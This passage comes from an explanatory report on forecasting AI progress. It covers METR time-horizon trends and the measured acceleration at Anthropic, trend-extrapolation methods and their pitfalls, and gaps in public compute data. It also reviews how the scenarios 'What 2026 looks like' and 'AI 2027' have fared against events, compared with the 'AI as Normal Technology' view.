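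Tying the index to effective compute could give the claim a firmer meaning. The AI Futures Project's model assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of ECI points. If a typical year used to bring a tenfold increase, a year at twice the pace would bring a hundredfold one. "Twice as fast" would then mean that Anthropic gained in one year what it would once have gained from two years of larger training runs and better algorithms. But the group doubts that a single number for training computation still determines capability, and Anthropic doesn't publish the figures that outsiders would need to check the claim.

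Another check is whether measures with their own units also sped up. Capability on the ECI tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon, so if the pace has doubled, horizons should take half as long to double. The doubling time was about 131 days in METR's data since 2023, and the latest report suggests about 110, which is 1.2 times as fast. This fits the 1.4x speedup for all developers better than it fits a doubling across the industry. It doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, since horizons cover several companies and METR has changed its tasks.

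The AECI also covers mostly tasks with clear answers. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's own warning that the acceleration might not extend to messy tasks that are harder to define. Choosing what to research is one such task. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

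### How the forecasts moved

Kokotajlo's forecasts for the Automated Coder had been getting earlier before the assessment. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* reports that his median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of the year. By August it was November 2027.

The acceleration at Anthropic still surprised the group. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues take METR's report to imply that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x. Less than three months earlier, the chance of an acceleration that large by November was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. Now all the authors think it will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

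Lifland and colleagues reached the new dates partly by running their old model many times and keeping only the runs that matched the 1.7x acceleration. The median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher in those runs is February 2027. But the model gave that acceleration less than a 4% chance, so the model may be wrong, and the few runs that match may do so for strange reasons. They looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. Requiring the runs also to match a 1.2x acceleration in May gives later dates. Their simpler methods, which don't depend on the full model, mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

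Other forecasters had also expected less. Greenblatt had predicted an acceleration of 1.15x to 1.3x during the year. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people were surprised, because Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5x six weeks earlier, when it released Claude Opus 5.5. The figure in the company's own documents had been rising since April. But these forecasters had reason to be cautious about a company's claims about itself, and METR's judgement was their first outside opinion.

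The forecasters' new dates depend heavily on a single, mostly redacted assessment of one company. If the true acceleration is 1.3x, which METR considers possible, they should return much of the way to their previous dates.

### More code than software

Even a correct estimate of how fast people produce something may not show how much more of it reaches anyone. *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (MIT Sloan, 2026) describes a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

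Under Kwa's formula, 2.8 times as much code should produce about 1.7 times as many releases if coding makes up half of the work that goes into a release. An increase of 1.3 times would fit a coding share of only about a quarter. Designing, reviewing and testing software may therefore matter more than Kwa assumed for research, or much of the extra code may be of little use. The 180% increase in code is the top of a range, so the typical gap may be smaller. A forecaster who correctly predicted the amount of code could still have badly overestimated the number of new programs, and their use by even more.

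But scores on tests of finished work can also rise faster than almost anyone expected. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects on which judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

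This score is easier to interpret than an ECI point because it counts finished projects of a kind that people pay for. A forecaster could use it to predict how many such projects AI will be able to do alone a year from now, but predicting freelancers' income from it would take several more steps. With a score of 41.3%, a client who gives every project to AI gets work below professional standard more than half the time, and has to check every project to find the failures. Even at 90%, checking may cost more than some projects are worth. Lower prices could also raise demand enough to leave freelancers with more work, as with programmers.

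## Forecasting by extending a trend

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to a series of past measurements and extending the curve into the future. Most forecasts that use METR's chart rely on this method. The forecaster has to choose a series, an axis to plot it against, a curve, and a threshold that represents the event of interest.

### Series, axis, curve and threshold

Suppose someone wants to know when AI will finish month-long software tasks. They could plot METR's 50% time horizons against the models' release dates, fit an exponential curve, and read off the date when the curve reaches 167 hours. A different choice at any of these steps gives a different date.

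The choice of series matters even if every candidate grows at the same rate. Naam compared 80% horizons for the same models and found that the horizon inferred from benchmarks was 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's own work. That gap is about five doublings, so if both series double every 3.6 months, the horizon for OpenAI's own work reaches any given length about 18 months after the benchmark horizon does.

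Forecasters usually plot AI progress against calendar time. Release dates are public, and a date stands in for everything that improves over the years, including chips, algorithms and data. But dates don't cause progress, so extending the trend assumes that the things that do will keep improving at the same combined rate. Forecasters can instead plot progress against computation, which is closer to a cause, but to put a date on the forecast they must also predict how fast computation will grow.

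In 2023, Epoch AI modeled when transformative AI might arrive by extending trends in computation. It projected spending, chip performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, combined them into effective compute, and calculated when this would pass the estimated amount needed for transformative AI. The median date was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025 and a 90% chance by 2084.

The requirement depended on how much text an AI would have to write before a human judge could reliably tell it from an expert's. In an internal poll, Epoch's staff estimated this at 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, starting from the length of a scientific paper. The threshold therefore came largely from guesses, although the growth rates came mostly from past data. Epoch presented the dates as an illustration of what the trends implied, not as its overall view.

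The period used to fit a trend can matter as much as the shape of the curve. In late November 2025, the best model's time horizon was about five hours and 20 minutes. Extending it for a year at METR's doubling time since 2023 (131 days) gives 37 hours, while using the doubling time since 2019 (196 days) gives 19. By November 2026 the best models had reached about a working week, so the shorter period gave the better forecast, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. A shorter period reflects a real change in pace sooner, but it includes fewer models, so one unusual model can skew the trend.

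The same data can also support curves that predict very different futures. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models released up to November 2025. Growth on their curve began to slow on 6 June 2025, and the curve's average squared error was about one-twelfth that of METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the S-curve because it measures errors in units of time. A tenfold error on GPT-2, whose horizon was about two seconds, adds almost nothing to the total error, while a 20% error on the newest model adds a lot. METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a given factor counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable, and say they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make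 a rigorous forecast.

Their S-curve implied a testable limit. A curve of this kind is at half its maximum when growth starts to slow, so horizons could at most double from their June 2025 level. Even twice the horizon of GPT-5, released two months later, is only about seven hours on METR's version 1.1, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026.

### Six ways to predict a test score

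*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) compared six extrapolation methods on past data before using one to make forecasts. Each method starts from either a model's release date or its training computation, then predicts a benchmark score directly or through an intermediate measure of general ability.

One intermediate measure is PC-1, a weighted combination of benchmark scores, with weights that capture as much as possible of the variation between models. The other is an Elo rating, which works as in chess. On the website Chatbot Arena, people see answers from two models and pick the better one, and a model gains points by winning. In the two-step methods, a straight line leads from the starting variable *x* to the intermediate measure *z*, and an S-curve leads from *z* to the score *y*:

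$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives an S-curve in *x*, the same shape that the direct method uses. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from the data used to fit the curve. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the straight line only to models that were the best so far, but they could also use weaker models to learn how general ability relates to scores.

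They divided 38 models into four groups by release date, fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the scores of the next. Then they added that group to the data and predicted the one after it, and so on. The typical errors for leading models, across six benchmarks, were as follows in percentage points:

| Method | Starting from release date | Starting from training computation |
|---|---|---|
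| Directly to the score | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Release date gave the two best results, even though it did worst in a separate test of how well each variable predicts scores across all models. This is probably because companies release small, cheap models alongside their best ones, so a model's release date is weak evidence of how good that model is but fairly strong evidence of how good the best model was at the time. The right variable therefore depends on whether the forecast is about typical models or the best ones.

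For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues went from release date through Elo. PC-1 had done slightly better, but many leading models lacked the benchmark scores it requires, and companies had mostly stopped disclosing training computation. They made one forecast for models running in simple software and another for models with the best publicly known set-up. Epoch AI later reported the best results at the end of 2025:

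| Benchmark | Forecast for January 2026, simple set-up | Forecast, best set-up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; experts score 1) | 0.73 | None | 1.13, on five of the seven tasks |

The set-up makes a big difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified with the simple software and 62.2% with the best.

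The method did fairly well on SWE-Bench Verified, was 16 points too low on Cybench, and badly underestimated progress on RE-Bench, where it predicted expert-level performance around December 2026, a year late. The 95% interval for that date, August 2025 to May 2033, included the right answer but was nearly eight years wide, so it ruled out very little. Pimpale and colleagues had RE-Bench results for only eight models, and warned that the new reasoning models could make all their forecasts too low. Some of their tests on past data covered only two months, so good results on those tests were weak evidence that the method could forecast most of a year ahead.

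Respondents to the AI Digest survey did about as well as the extrapolation on two of the three benchmarks. Their median forecasts were 88% for SWE-Bench Verified, 62% for Cybench and 1.1 for RE-Bench. Epoch AI attributes the survey's miss on Cybench partly to respondents who didn't extrapolate the trend, but this extrapolation missed by nearly as much.

### A trend lasts as long as its causes

METR's trend covers a period when AI companies were rapidly increasing their computation. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) calculates what would happen to time horizons if that increase slowed.

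They began with two observations: OpenAI's time horizons and its computation for research and training had both grown at steady exponential rates. Then they assumed that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute, and that better algorithms come from running more experiments, with computation as the only limit. If training and experiments also keep their shares of the total, it follows that

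$$\text{growth rate of horizon} = k \times \text{growth rate of computation}$$

where *k* is a constant that they estimated from past data. These are exponential growth rates, so halving the growth rate of something that increases fivefold a year means that it increases about 2.2-fold (the square root of five). If the growth rate of computation halves, horizons take twice as long to double. A slowdown in computation does damage in two ways, because companies train smaller models than they would have and also run fewer of the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

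Whitfill and colleagues checked part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use much the same algorithms but differ in training computation. In both families, ten times the computation gave a horizon roughly 2.8 times as long. The relationship weakened a little for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider two families decisive.

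The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, which imply that its computation will grow more slowly from about 2028. Under those projections, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

When growth slows, harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need comes after the slowdown. Suppose horizons double every four months until the start of 2028 and every eight months from then on. A milestone that the original trend would have reached in May 2028 is delayed by four months, while one it would have reached in January 2030 is delayed by two years.

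Some assumptions affect the forecast more than others. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers as a second source of better algorithms, halving the growth of computation cut the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But when they assumed that extra computation helps larger models less, which the data weakly supported, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven.

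AI has since reached a horizon of roughly one week, before the projected slowdown began, so the projected dates are outdated. The assumption that only computation limits algorithmic progress also looks doubtful, because METR attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI's own contribution to research. Whitfill and colleagues had said that their model would stop working if AI could keep speeding up its own development without more chips.

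Computation could still become the limit on AI progress, since experiments need it. If horizons now double every 3.6 months and a slowdown halves that pace, going from month-long to year-long tasks would take 26 months instead of 13.

### Gaps in the public record

Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but ended up auditing the data. Of the 62 systems in the August 2026 audit, 43 have an estimate of training computation and 26 have a METR time horizon, but only seven have both. All 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download, have a computation estimate, and none has a METR horizon. Adding another hundred systems with the same pattern would not help. Someone would have to test open models on METR's tasks, or companies would have to disclose more. Whitfill and colleagues instead estimated OpenAI's computation from tax filings and other estimates, with some guesswork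 about which chips it used.

The evidence also comes from very few sources. METR's time-horizon programme accounts for 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%). By a standard measure of concentration, the whole set is equivalent to fewer than two equally large sources.

A new version of a test can change the gaps between models' scores, as well as raise or lower them all. Costa compared seven models that METR had measured with both the original tasks and version 1.1. When a model's horizon was twice another's in the original version, it was about 2.3 times the other's in the new one. A chart that joins old results to new ones could therefore show growth speeding up even if AI kept improving at the same pace. METR warned that it couldn't directly compare the two versions' growth rates over the whole period, because it hadn't retested the models from before 2023.

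With seven models, the true stretch could be anywhere from almost nothing to a 2.6-fold increase for each old doubling. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in slope would take about 31 models tested on both versions. The result can also depend on the scale used for the scores. For six models tested on both the general-knowledge test MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, gaps between models were about 1.3 times as large on MMLU-Pro in percentage points, but about the same size on both tests in log-odds.

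Because of these gaps, no one can make a convincing public forecast of the leading closed models' horizons from their training computation. For the same reason, it is wrong to treat 52 METR results as 52 independent confirmations, or to combine two versions of a test without checking how they relate. But a forecaster can still extend the trend in METR's horizons by release date, which requires no computation figures, and companies can make better forecasts with their private data. Costa agrees that forecasting is still possible.

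The audit covers a sample chosen by one author, not every important system, and Costa lists four known omissions. Another sample would give different percentages, but the split between open and closed models would probably remain because it comes from what companies publish and which models METR tests.

### Capabilities missing from the list

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, objects that forecasters can only extend trends in things people already measure. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng published a table in *Harvard Business Review* of what AI could and couldn't do. It doesn't mention answering questions, understanding a text, creating images, programming or mathematics, which were the most prominent abilities of AI by 2025. Someone who extended every trend in the table would have missed nearly everything that made AI important.

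Economists have made similar mistakes. In 2013 Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well at tasks whose rules a programmer could write out, but language models now do many tasks that nobody knows how to reduce to rules. Later in the decade, some economists described AI as a cheap source of predictions because the best systems of the time made predictions from labelled examples, but newer systems also write and draw.

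Erdil thinks Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate of AI's economic effect has the same fault. Acemoglu assumes that language models can affect about 20% of work, that automating 23% of that work is worth the cost, and that doing so cuts the cost of those tasks by around 15%. Multiplying these gives an economic gain of less than 1% in ten years. Erdil considers this reasonable for a somewhat better version of 2024's AI, but the estimate leaves out every task that AI couldn't yet do.

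Scores near zero cause a milder form of the same problem. In March 2025, Erdil warned that if a good benchmark for remote work existed, AI would do very poorly on it, and extending a straight line through the scores might suggest that success was decades away. The best score on the Remote Labor Index did start near zero in October 2025, but it passed 40% about a year later.

Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often better at predicting the pace of progress on tasks AI can already do to some extent. For tasks AI can't do, he would start from the human brain. He estimates that 10<sup>24</sup> operations are enough to train a system as capable as a 30-year-old, given the right algorithm. Evolution produced such an algorithm using at most 10<sup>45</sup> operations, and AI developers have used perhaps 10<sup>26</sup> to 10<sup>30</sup> so far.

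If the search could end with equal probability at any order of magnitude between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>45</sup>, a thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of those 15 orders of magnitude and give a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, but says the chance of human-level AI by 2030 should be well above 10%, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

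This is still extrapolation, because the thousandfold increase comes from extending the growth of computation. Erdil extends a trend in inputs instead of test scores and takes the threshold from biology. This helps because computation was measurable long before AI could program or draw. But the result depends heavily on an assumed probability distribution spanning 15 orders of magnitude, for which there is almost no evidence.

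His reasoning about the order of progress has done better. He expected scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than many people thought, because evolution made humans much more efficient at seeing and moving than at science. AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems in 2026 fit that expectation.

### When to predict a bend

No exponential trend in AI can continue forever, but knowing this isn't enough to predict when one will stop. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects cases in which forecasters expected a trend to level off sooner than it did. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would soon flatten out, but they kept falling. Official forecasters predicted year after year that growth in solar power would level off, but it continued. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to METR's data, and the next new model exceeded it.

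These are hand-picked failures, so they don't show how often trends continue. The essay also includes a trend that did stop, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stayed at about 3,500 km/h because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

Experts can also be too slow to follow a trend. Cotra forecast a median horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. Two months later, she no longer thought it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks by then. Agents had already built a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, though the results weren't perfect.

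Simple trends can do better than experts partly because they include the effects of causes nobody has identified. An expert who sees one training method reaching its limits may expect a plateau because the next method doesn't exist yet. Ge and colleagues reply that breakthroughs have been common, but nothing guarantees that the next one will arrive on time.

For someone who knows nothing about the causes, Astral Codex Ten suggests assuming that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Under a simple version of this rule, the chance that a trend of age *t* ends within a further time *s* is

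$$P = \frac{s}{t+s}$$

If AI's current trend began in 2019, it was seven years old in 2026, and the chance of it ending within two years was 2/(7+2), or 22%. The chance is higher for a more recent trend. The faster growth in METR's time horizons dates from about 2024, so it was only about three years old by the end of 2026, and the same rule gives a 2/(3+2), or 40%, chance that it ends within two years. A forecast that time horizons will keep growing tenfold a year is therefore much less safe than a forecast that AI will keep improving.

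To improve on this rule, anyone who predicts a bend in the trend should name a cause and a date. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, written in early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computation. After that, computation for reinforcement learning could not keep growing much faster than the total for long. Horizons were still growing about tenfold a year in November 2026, so the prediction now depends on whether growth slows in 2027.

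Ge and colleagues made a similar argument with a second model, which separates the basic ability of language models from the gains due to reasoning. It predicted that the gains from reasoning would start to level off after June 2026, and no clear slowdown had appeared by November. The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues describe would be easier to detect early, because it would start with OpenAI's spending. If the company's computation is still growing at its old rate in 2028, a forecaster can drop that reason for expecting a slowdown without waiting for the next time horizon measurement.

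## Forecasting by writing a scenario

A trend covers one quantity and leaves out how people will react to it. If AI becomes very good at hacking, for example, its developer may tighten security, and a rival government may try to steal the model first. A scenario forecast puts such events into a dated story in which each one helps cause the next. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote two of the best-known AI scenarios, one alone in 2021 and one with four co-authors in 2025. Enough time has passed to check much of both.

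### What a story adds

For *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), he wrote a history of 2022, assumed that it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and carried on year by year. Most storytellers choose an ending first and arrange events to reach it. Working forwards means judging how likely each event is if all the earlier ones have happened:

$$P(A_1, \ldots, A_n) = P(A_1)\,P(A_2 \mid A_1)\cdots P(A_n \mid A_1, \ldots, A_{n-1})$$

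Answers to separate questions leave out how one event affects another. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that spies will steal a leading AI model by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance that the US government will take control of an AI company by then. If a theft would provoke a takeover, so that either both happen or neither does, the chance of both is 50%. If a takeover would bring military security that prevents theft, so that only one of them happens, the chance of both is zero. The forecaster's two answers are the same in either case. Someone writing a scenario has to decide which event comes first and what it leads to.

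Writers also have to keep their numbers consistent. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a fictional company called OpenBrain stands for whichever US company leads in AI. In 2026 it earns $35 billion, spends $40 billion on computing and needs six gigawatts of power. A writer who doubled the spending would have to explain which customers or investors paid for it and where the extra electricity came from. Someone answering separate questions about revenue, spending and power could easily give inconsistent numbers.

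Writing a story can also raise questions that the writer hadn't thought to ask. In an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo says he didn't think to ask how chatbots would talk about their own feelings until he reached that part of his 2021 story. He guessed that companies would first train them to deny having any, and would later try more interesting answers because users disliked the denials. He now considers this partly right. He adds that writing out every step can make a possibility look more plausible, or less plausible if the plot has holes that the writer can't fix.

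### What each detail costs

The more details a scenario has, the less likely it is to be true as a whole. If a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all ten is 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or about 11%. With 20 steps it's about 1%.

A scenario's probability depends on how closely its steps are connected. If the first of ten steps has an 80% chance and each later step has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has about a 50% chance. A scenario that follows closely from one doubtful assumption is therefore much more credible than one that needs ten separate surprises. Readers can't easily tell which kind they are reading, because scenario writers seldom give a probability for each step.

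Readers also tend to make the opposite mistake, because details can make a story feel more likely. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, even though an invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension alone. The invasion gave the second group a good reason for a suspension, and the first group may not have thought of one.

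Kokotajlo accepts that each layer of speculation makes a story less likely to be right, and he regards stories as a complement to ordinary forecasts. In 2021 he challenged anyone who would later count his errors against him to produce a story written that year that was just as detailed and more accurate. This is a fair way to compare stories, because any detailed account of the future looks very unlikely beforehand, including the one that comes true. But it doesn't show whether readers would have learned more from a few trend lines.

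### How the 2021 scenario did

Many of Kokotajlo's claims in 2021 were about measurable quantities. He predicted that the largest models of 2023 would have about half a trillion parameters and cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and that revenue would cover that cost within about a year. The largest training run of 2024 would use around 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. By 2025, cheaper computing and better algorithms would have cut the cost of training a giant model from a billion dollars to ten million. In 2026, AI would not yet have sped up world economic growth. Other claims were much vaguer, such as "The hype is building."

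*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) reviews 35 predictions that Kokotajlo's story made for 2022 to 2024. The reviewer judged 19 right, nine ambiguous or partly right, and seven wrong. Accuracy fell from seven right out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024. The reviewer also rated each prediction's difficulty from 1 (common knowledge) to 5 (no trend to go on). All the wrong predictions rated at least 3, meaning they went beyond what experts already agreed on. Technical predictions seemed to do better than social ones.

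This is a good record for a story written a year before ChatGPT, but the scores are rough. The reviewer spent about an hour on them and changed several after hearing from Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*. Reviewers can also disagree about what happened. Kokotajlo wrote that 2024 would bring no "substantially bigger" models. The 2025 reviewer listed this among the most impressive predictions, while Collier counted it as a miss because companies did train some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed with Collier. Kokotajlo had never specified how much bigger a model had to be to count as "substantially bigger".

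His clearest misses involved factories and politics. He expected new factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, but they opened late and the shortage got worse. He also expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories by 2026. He told Collier that he had basically got this wrong, though he still isn't sure how much hidden influence AI has.

He sometimes predicted the right event with the wrong cause. In the story, useful AI agents arrive around 2025 because companies train language models on games such as Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation. Agents did arrive at about that time, but companies had trained them on programming, mathematics and web research. The forecast would count as correct on a yes-or-no question about whether agents would arrive, but it would have misled anyone using it to predict what agents would be good at first,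 because that depends on how companies trained them.

### The numbers in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo and his co-authors published the second scenario in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Their forecast through the end of 2026 mostly extends trends in computing, algorithms and test scores. In 2027, AI starts to speed up AI research a great deal, and the story depends on how much. That year, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task. The authors thought this could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

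| Date in the scenario | What happens | What happened in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | AI scores 85% on SWE-Bench Verified | 74.5% |
| June 2025 | Investors value the leading company at $500 billion | OpenAI had that valuation in October 2025 |
| End of 2025 | The leading company has annualised revenue of $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Early 2026 | AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast | Less, by the authors' estimates in August 2026 |
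| Mid-2026 | China begins to merge its AI companies' research | No sign of this by August 2026 |
| End of 2026 | Annualised revenue reaches $55 billion, and AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast | Not yet due |
| January 2027 | AI makes algorithmic progress three times as fast | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | AI surpasses the best human programmers, and algorithmic progress is four times as fast | Not yet due |

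According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the year in the title of *AI 2027* was roughly the single most likely year for AI to surpass humans, but the authors' median dates ranged from 2028 to 2035. The most likely year can come well before the median if the remaining probability is spread over many later years. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander describes the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The authors therefore expected progress to be somewhat slower than in the story, though the title is easy to misread as their best guess.

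AI Futures Project published its first grades of the scenario in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each numerical prediction, it calculated how fast real progress had been compared with the scenario. On SWE-Bench Verified, for example, the best score started at 72%, and by mid-2025 it had risen by less than a fifth of the predicted gain. Overall, the group concluded that real progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

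That figure depends heavily on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing, where progress was mostly on schedule. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They instead averaged within each category first, because they consider computing less important than what AI can do with it. This is reasonable, but someone with other priorities could have published 84% from the same results.

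The time horizon received two grades because the original chart contained a mistake. Horizons were growing at 66% of the pace predicted by the published curve, but at 104% of the pace predicted by a curve the forecasting model actually produced.

The authors then used the overall pace to adjust their dates. The scenario has coding fully automated at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 32 months and arrive in late 2027. They expected it somewhat later than that because growth in training computation and staff would probably slow.

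In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. They had also dropped the test-score predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, so the higher estimate doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up. They considered the story's account of coding automation in early 2026 very accurate. The worst numerical miss was public attention to AI, which showed no increase in the survey they had chosen, though they suspect the survey was a poor measure.

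### Behind in August, ahead in November

Three months later, the same forecasters, Lifland and colleagues, estimated that the 1.7x acceleration implied by METR's assessment of Anthropic was five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

Both statements can be true because they compare different things. The August figure averages several observables, including revenue and company valuations, over the period since April 2025. The November figure covers only one observable, the speed-up due to AI, at one company in one autumn.

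Combining them into a single position in the story gives an absurd result. At 75% of the scenario's pace, reality would have covered 12 months of the story by August 2026, reaching the story's April 2026. If reality were five months ahead in November, it would have reached the story's April 2027. That would mean a year of the story happened in three months, which nobody thinks is true.

The forecasters also changed their minds about AI's contribution to research. In August it was one of the measures furthest behind schedule, but in November it was the only one ahead. METR had seen evidence inside Anthropic that the forecasters didn't have in August. Either their August estimate was too low or METR's is too high.

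The size of the lead is also uncertain. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat a fourfold increase in algorithmic progress as roughly a doubling of overall progress, because better algorithms account for about half of the total. By that conversion, a 1.7-fold increase in overall progress corresponds to about a threefold increase in algorithmic progress, which the scenario reaches in January 2027. That is two months after November, or four months after September, the middle of METR's visit.

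A single figure for pace assumes that all parts of the story run early or late together. If research speeds up earlier than in the story while company valuations lag behind it, the scenario was wrong about how the two are connected, and stretching or shrinking its timeline can't fix that. AI may not have to be as capable as the scenario assumed before it helps with research, or Anthropic may be unusual. It would be more informative to list each observable separately and then check whether one led to another as the scenario predicted.

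Others have reached quite different verdicts. In autumn 2025, the outside review *Checking in on AI-2027* put reality only about a month behind the story. In November 2026, Naam argued that the scenario was far too optimistic about work inside AI companies. At 80% reliability, the tasks AI can do in the scenario are 111 times as long as those it can do for OpenAI's staff, and 114 times as long as those it can do for Google's. These lengths are hard to compare across kinds of work, but such a large gap is difficult to dismiss entirely. So in the same month, observers could call *AI 2027* too slow because of research acceleration and much too fast because of task length.

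### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who would drop AGI as a target, published a rival account in the same month as *AI 2027*. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes four stages: inventing AI methods, building products, people first using those products, and the products spreading through the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to determine how fast the world changes. A hospital has to test an AI, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and a better model doesn't speed up all of this. So they expect large economic effects to take decades.

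This makes adoption and diffusion their main variables, and they are careful about how to measure both. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but most used it so little that it was involved in no more than 3.5% of working hours. Whether AI seems to have spread widely or hardly begun to spread therefore depends on whether a forecaster counts users or hours.

The accounts disagree most clearly about what happens after AI becomes very capable. In *AI 2027*, AI surpasses people at every task within a year of automating coding. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Contests between AI and skilled people could test both claims. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many more jobs to consist of supervising AI, so they would predict a long period in which AI is highly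 capable but people still make most of the important decisions.

Evidence from 2026 partly supports both accounts. METR's findings at Anthropic fit the idea that AI can speed up AI research without waiting for the wider economy. The finding that AI raised coding activity far more than software releases fits the idea that other work soon becomes the limit. The two findings are compatible because the first is about one AI company and the second is about publicly released software.

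Slow adoption in 2026 is also weak evidence against *AI 2027*, because the scenario includes some of it. In the scenario, AI agents struggle to win many users in 2025, and procurement rules delay the US military's use of AI in late 2026. In a joint article for the magazine *Asterisk* in 2025, contributors to both accounts agreed that AI will be a normal technology until it becomes far more capable, and that a secret, very rapid acceleration of AI research would be dangerous. An official deciding which account to believe should therefore pay more attention to what AI does inside the leading companies than to how many people use chatbots.

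### Preparing for a story without betting on it

A scenario can be useful even to someone who thinks it probably won't happen. Sarma and colleagues at RAND compare AI scenarios with military planning. Defence officials prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because the conflict is plausible and would be very damaging if they were unprepared. Sarma and colleagues argue that governments should use AI forecasts the same way, to choose which situations to prepare for.

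A government that plans around a single forecast may be unprepared if that forecast is wrong. If it were sure that *AI 2027* was right, it might put all its effort into emergency measures for one year and have nothing left if the crisis came in 2031. A government sure that AI would spread slowly might have no plan for a stolen model. Practising how to respond to a theft, or hiring people who can evaluate AI, would help in either case. Preparing for a difficult scenario also tends to produce tools that work in easier ones.

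Sarma and colleagues would combine such plans with triggers, observable events that make officials reconsider. Two examples are AI completing software projects of several weeks without help and AI automating more than half of AI research. Officials would have to define both more exactly. A two-week threshold could be only one doubling away if it requires 50% reliability on METR's tasks, but much further off if it requires 80% reliability on ordinary company projects.

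They also want forecasters to ask conditional questions. An official who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether any policy would change that chance. A forecast of 20% under current policy and 8% with better security at AI companies would be more useful. Scenario writers can suggest which policies to ask about, because they have to describe what people do at each point in the story.

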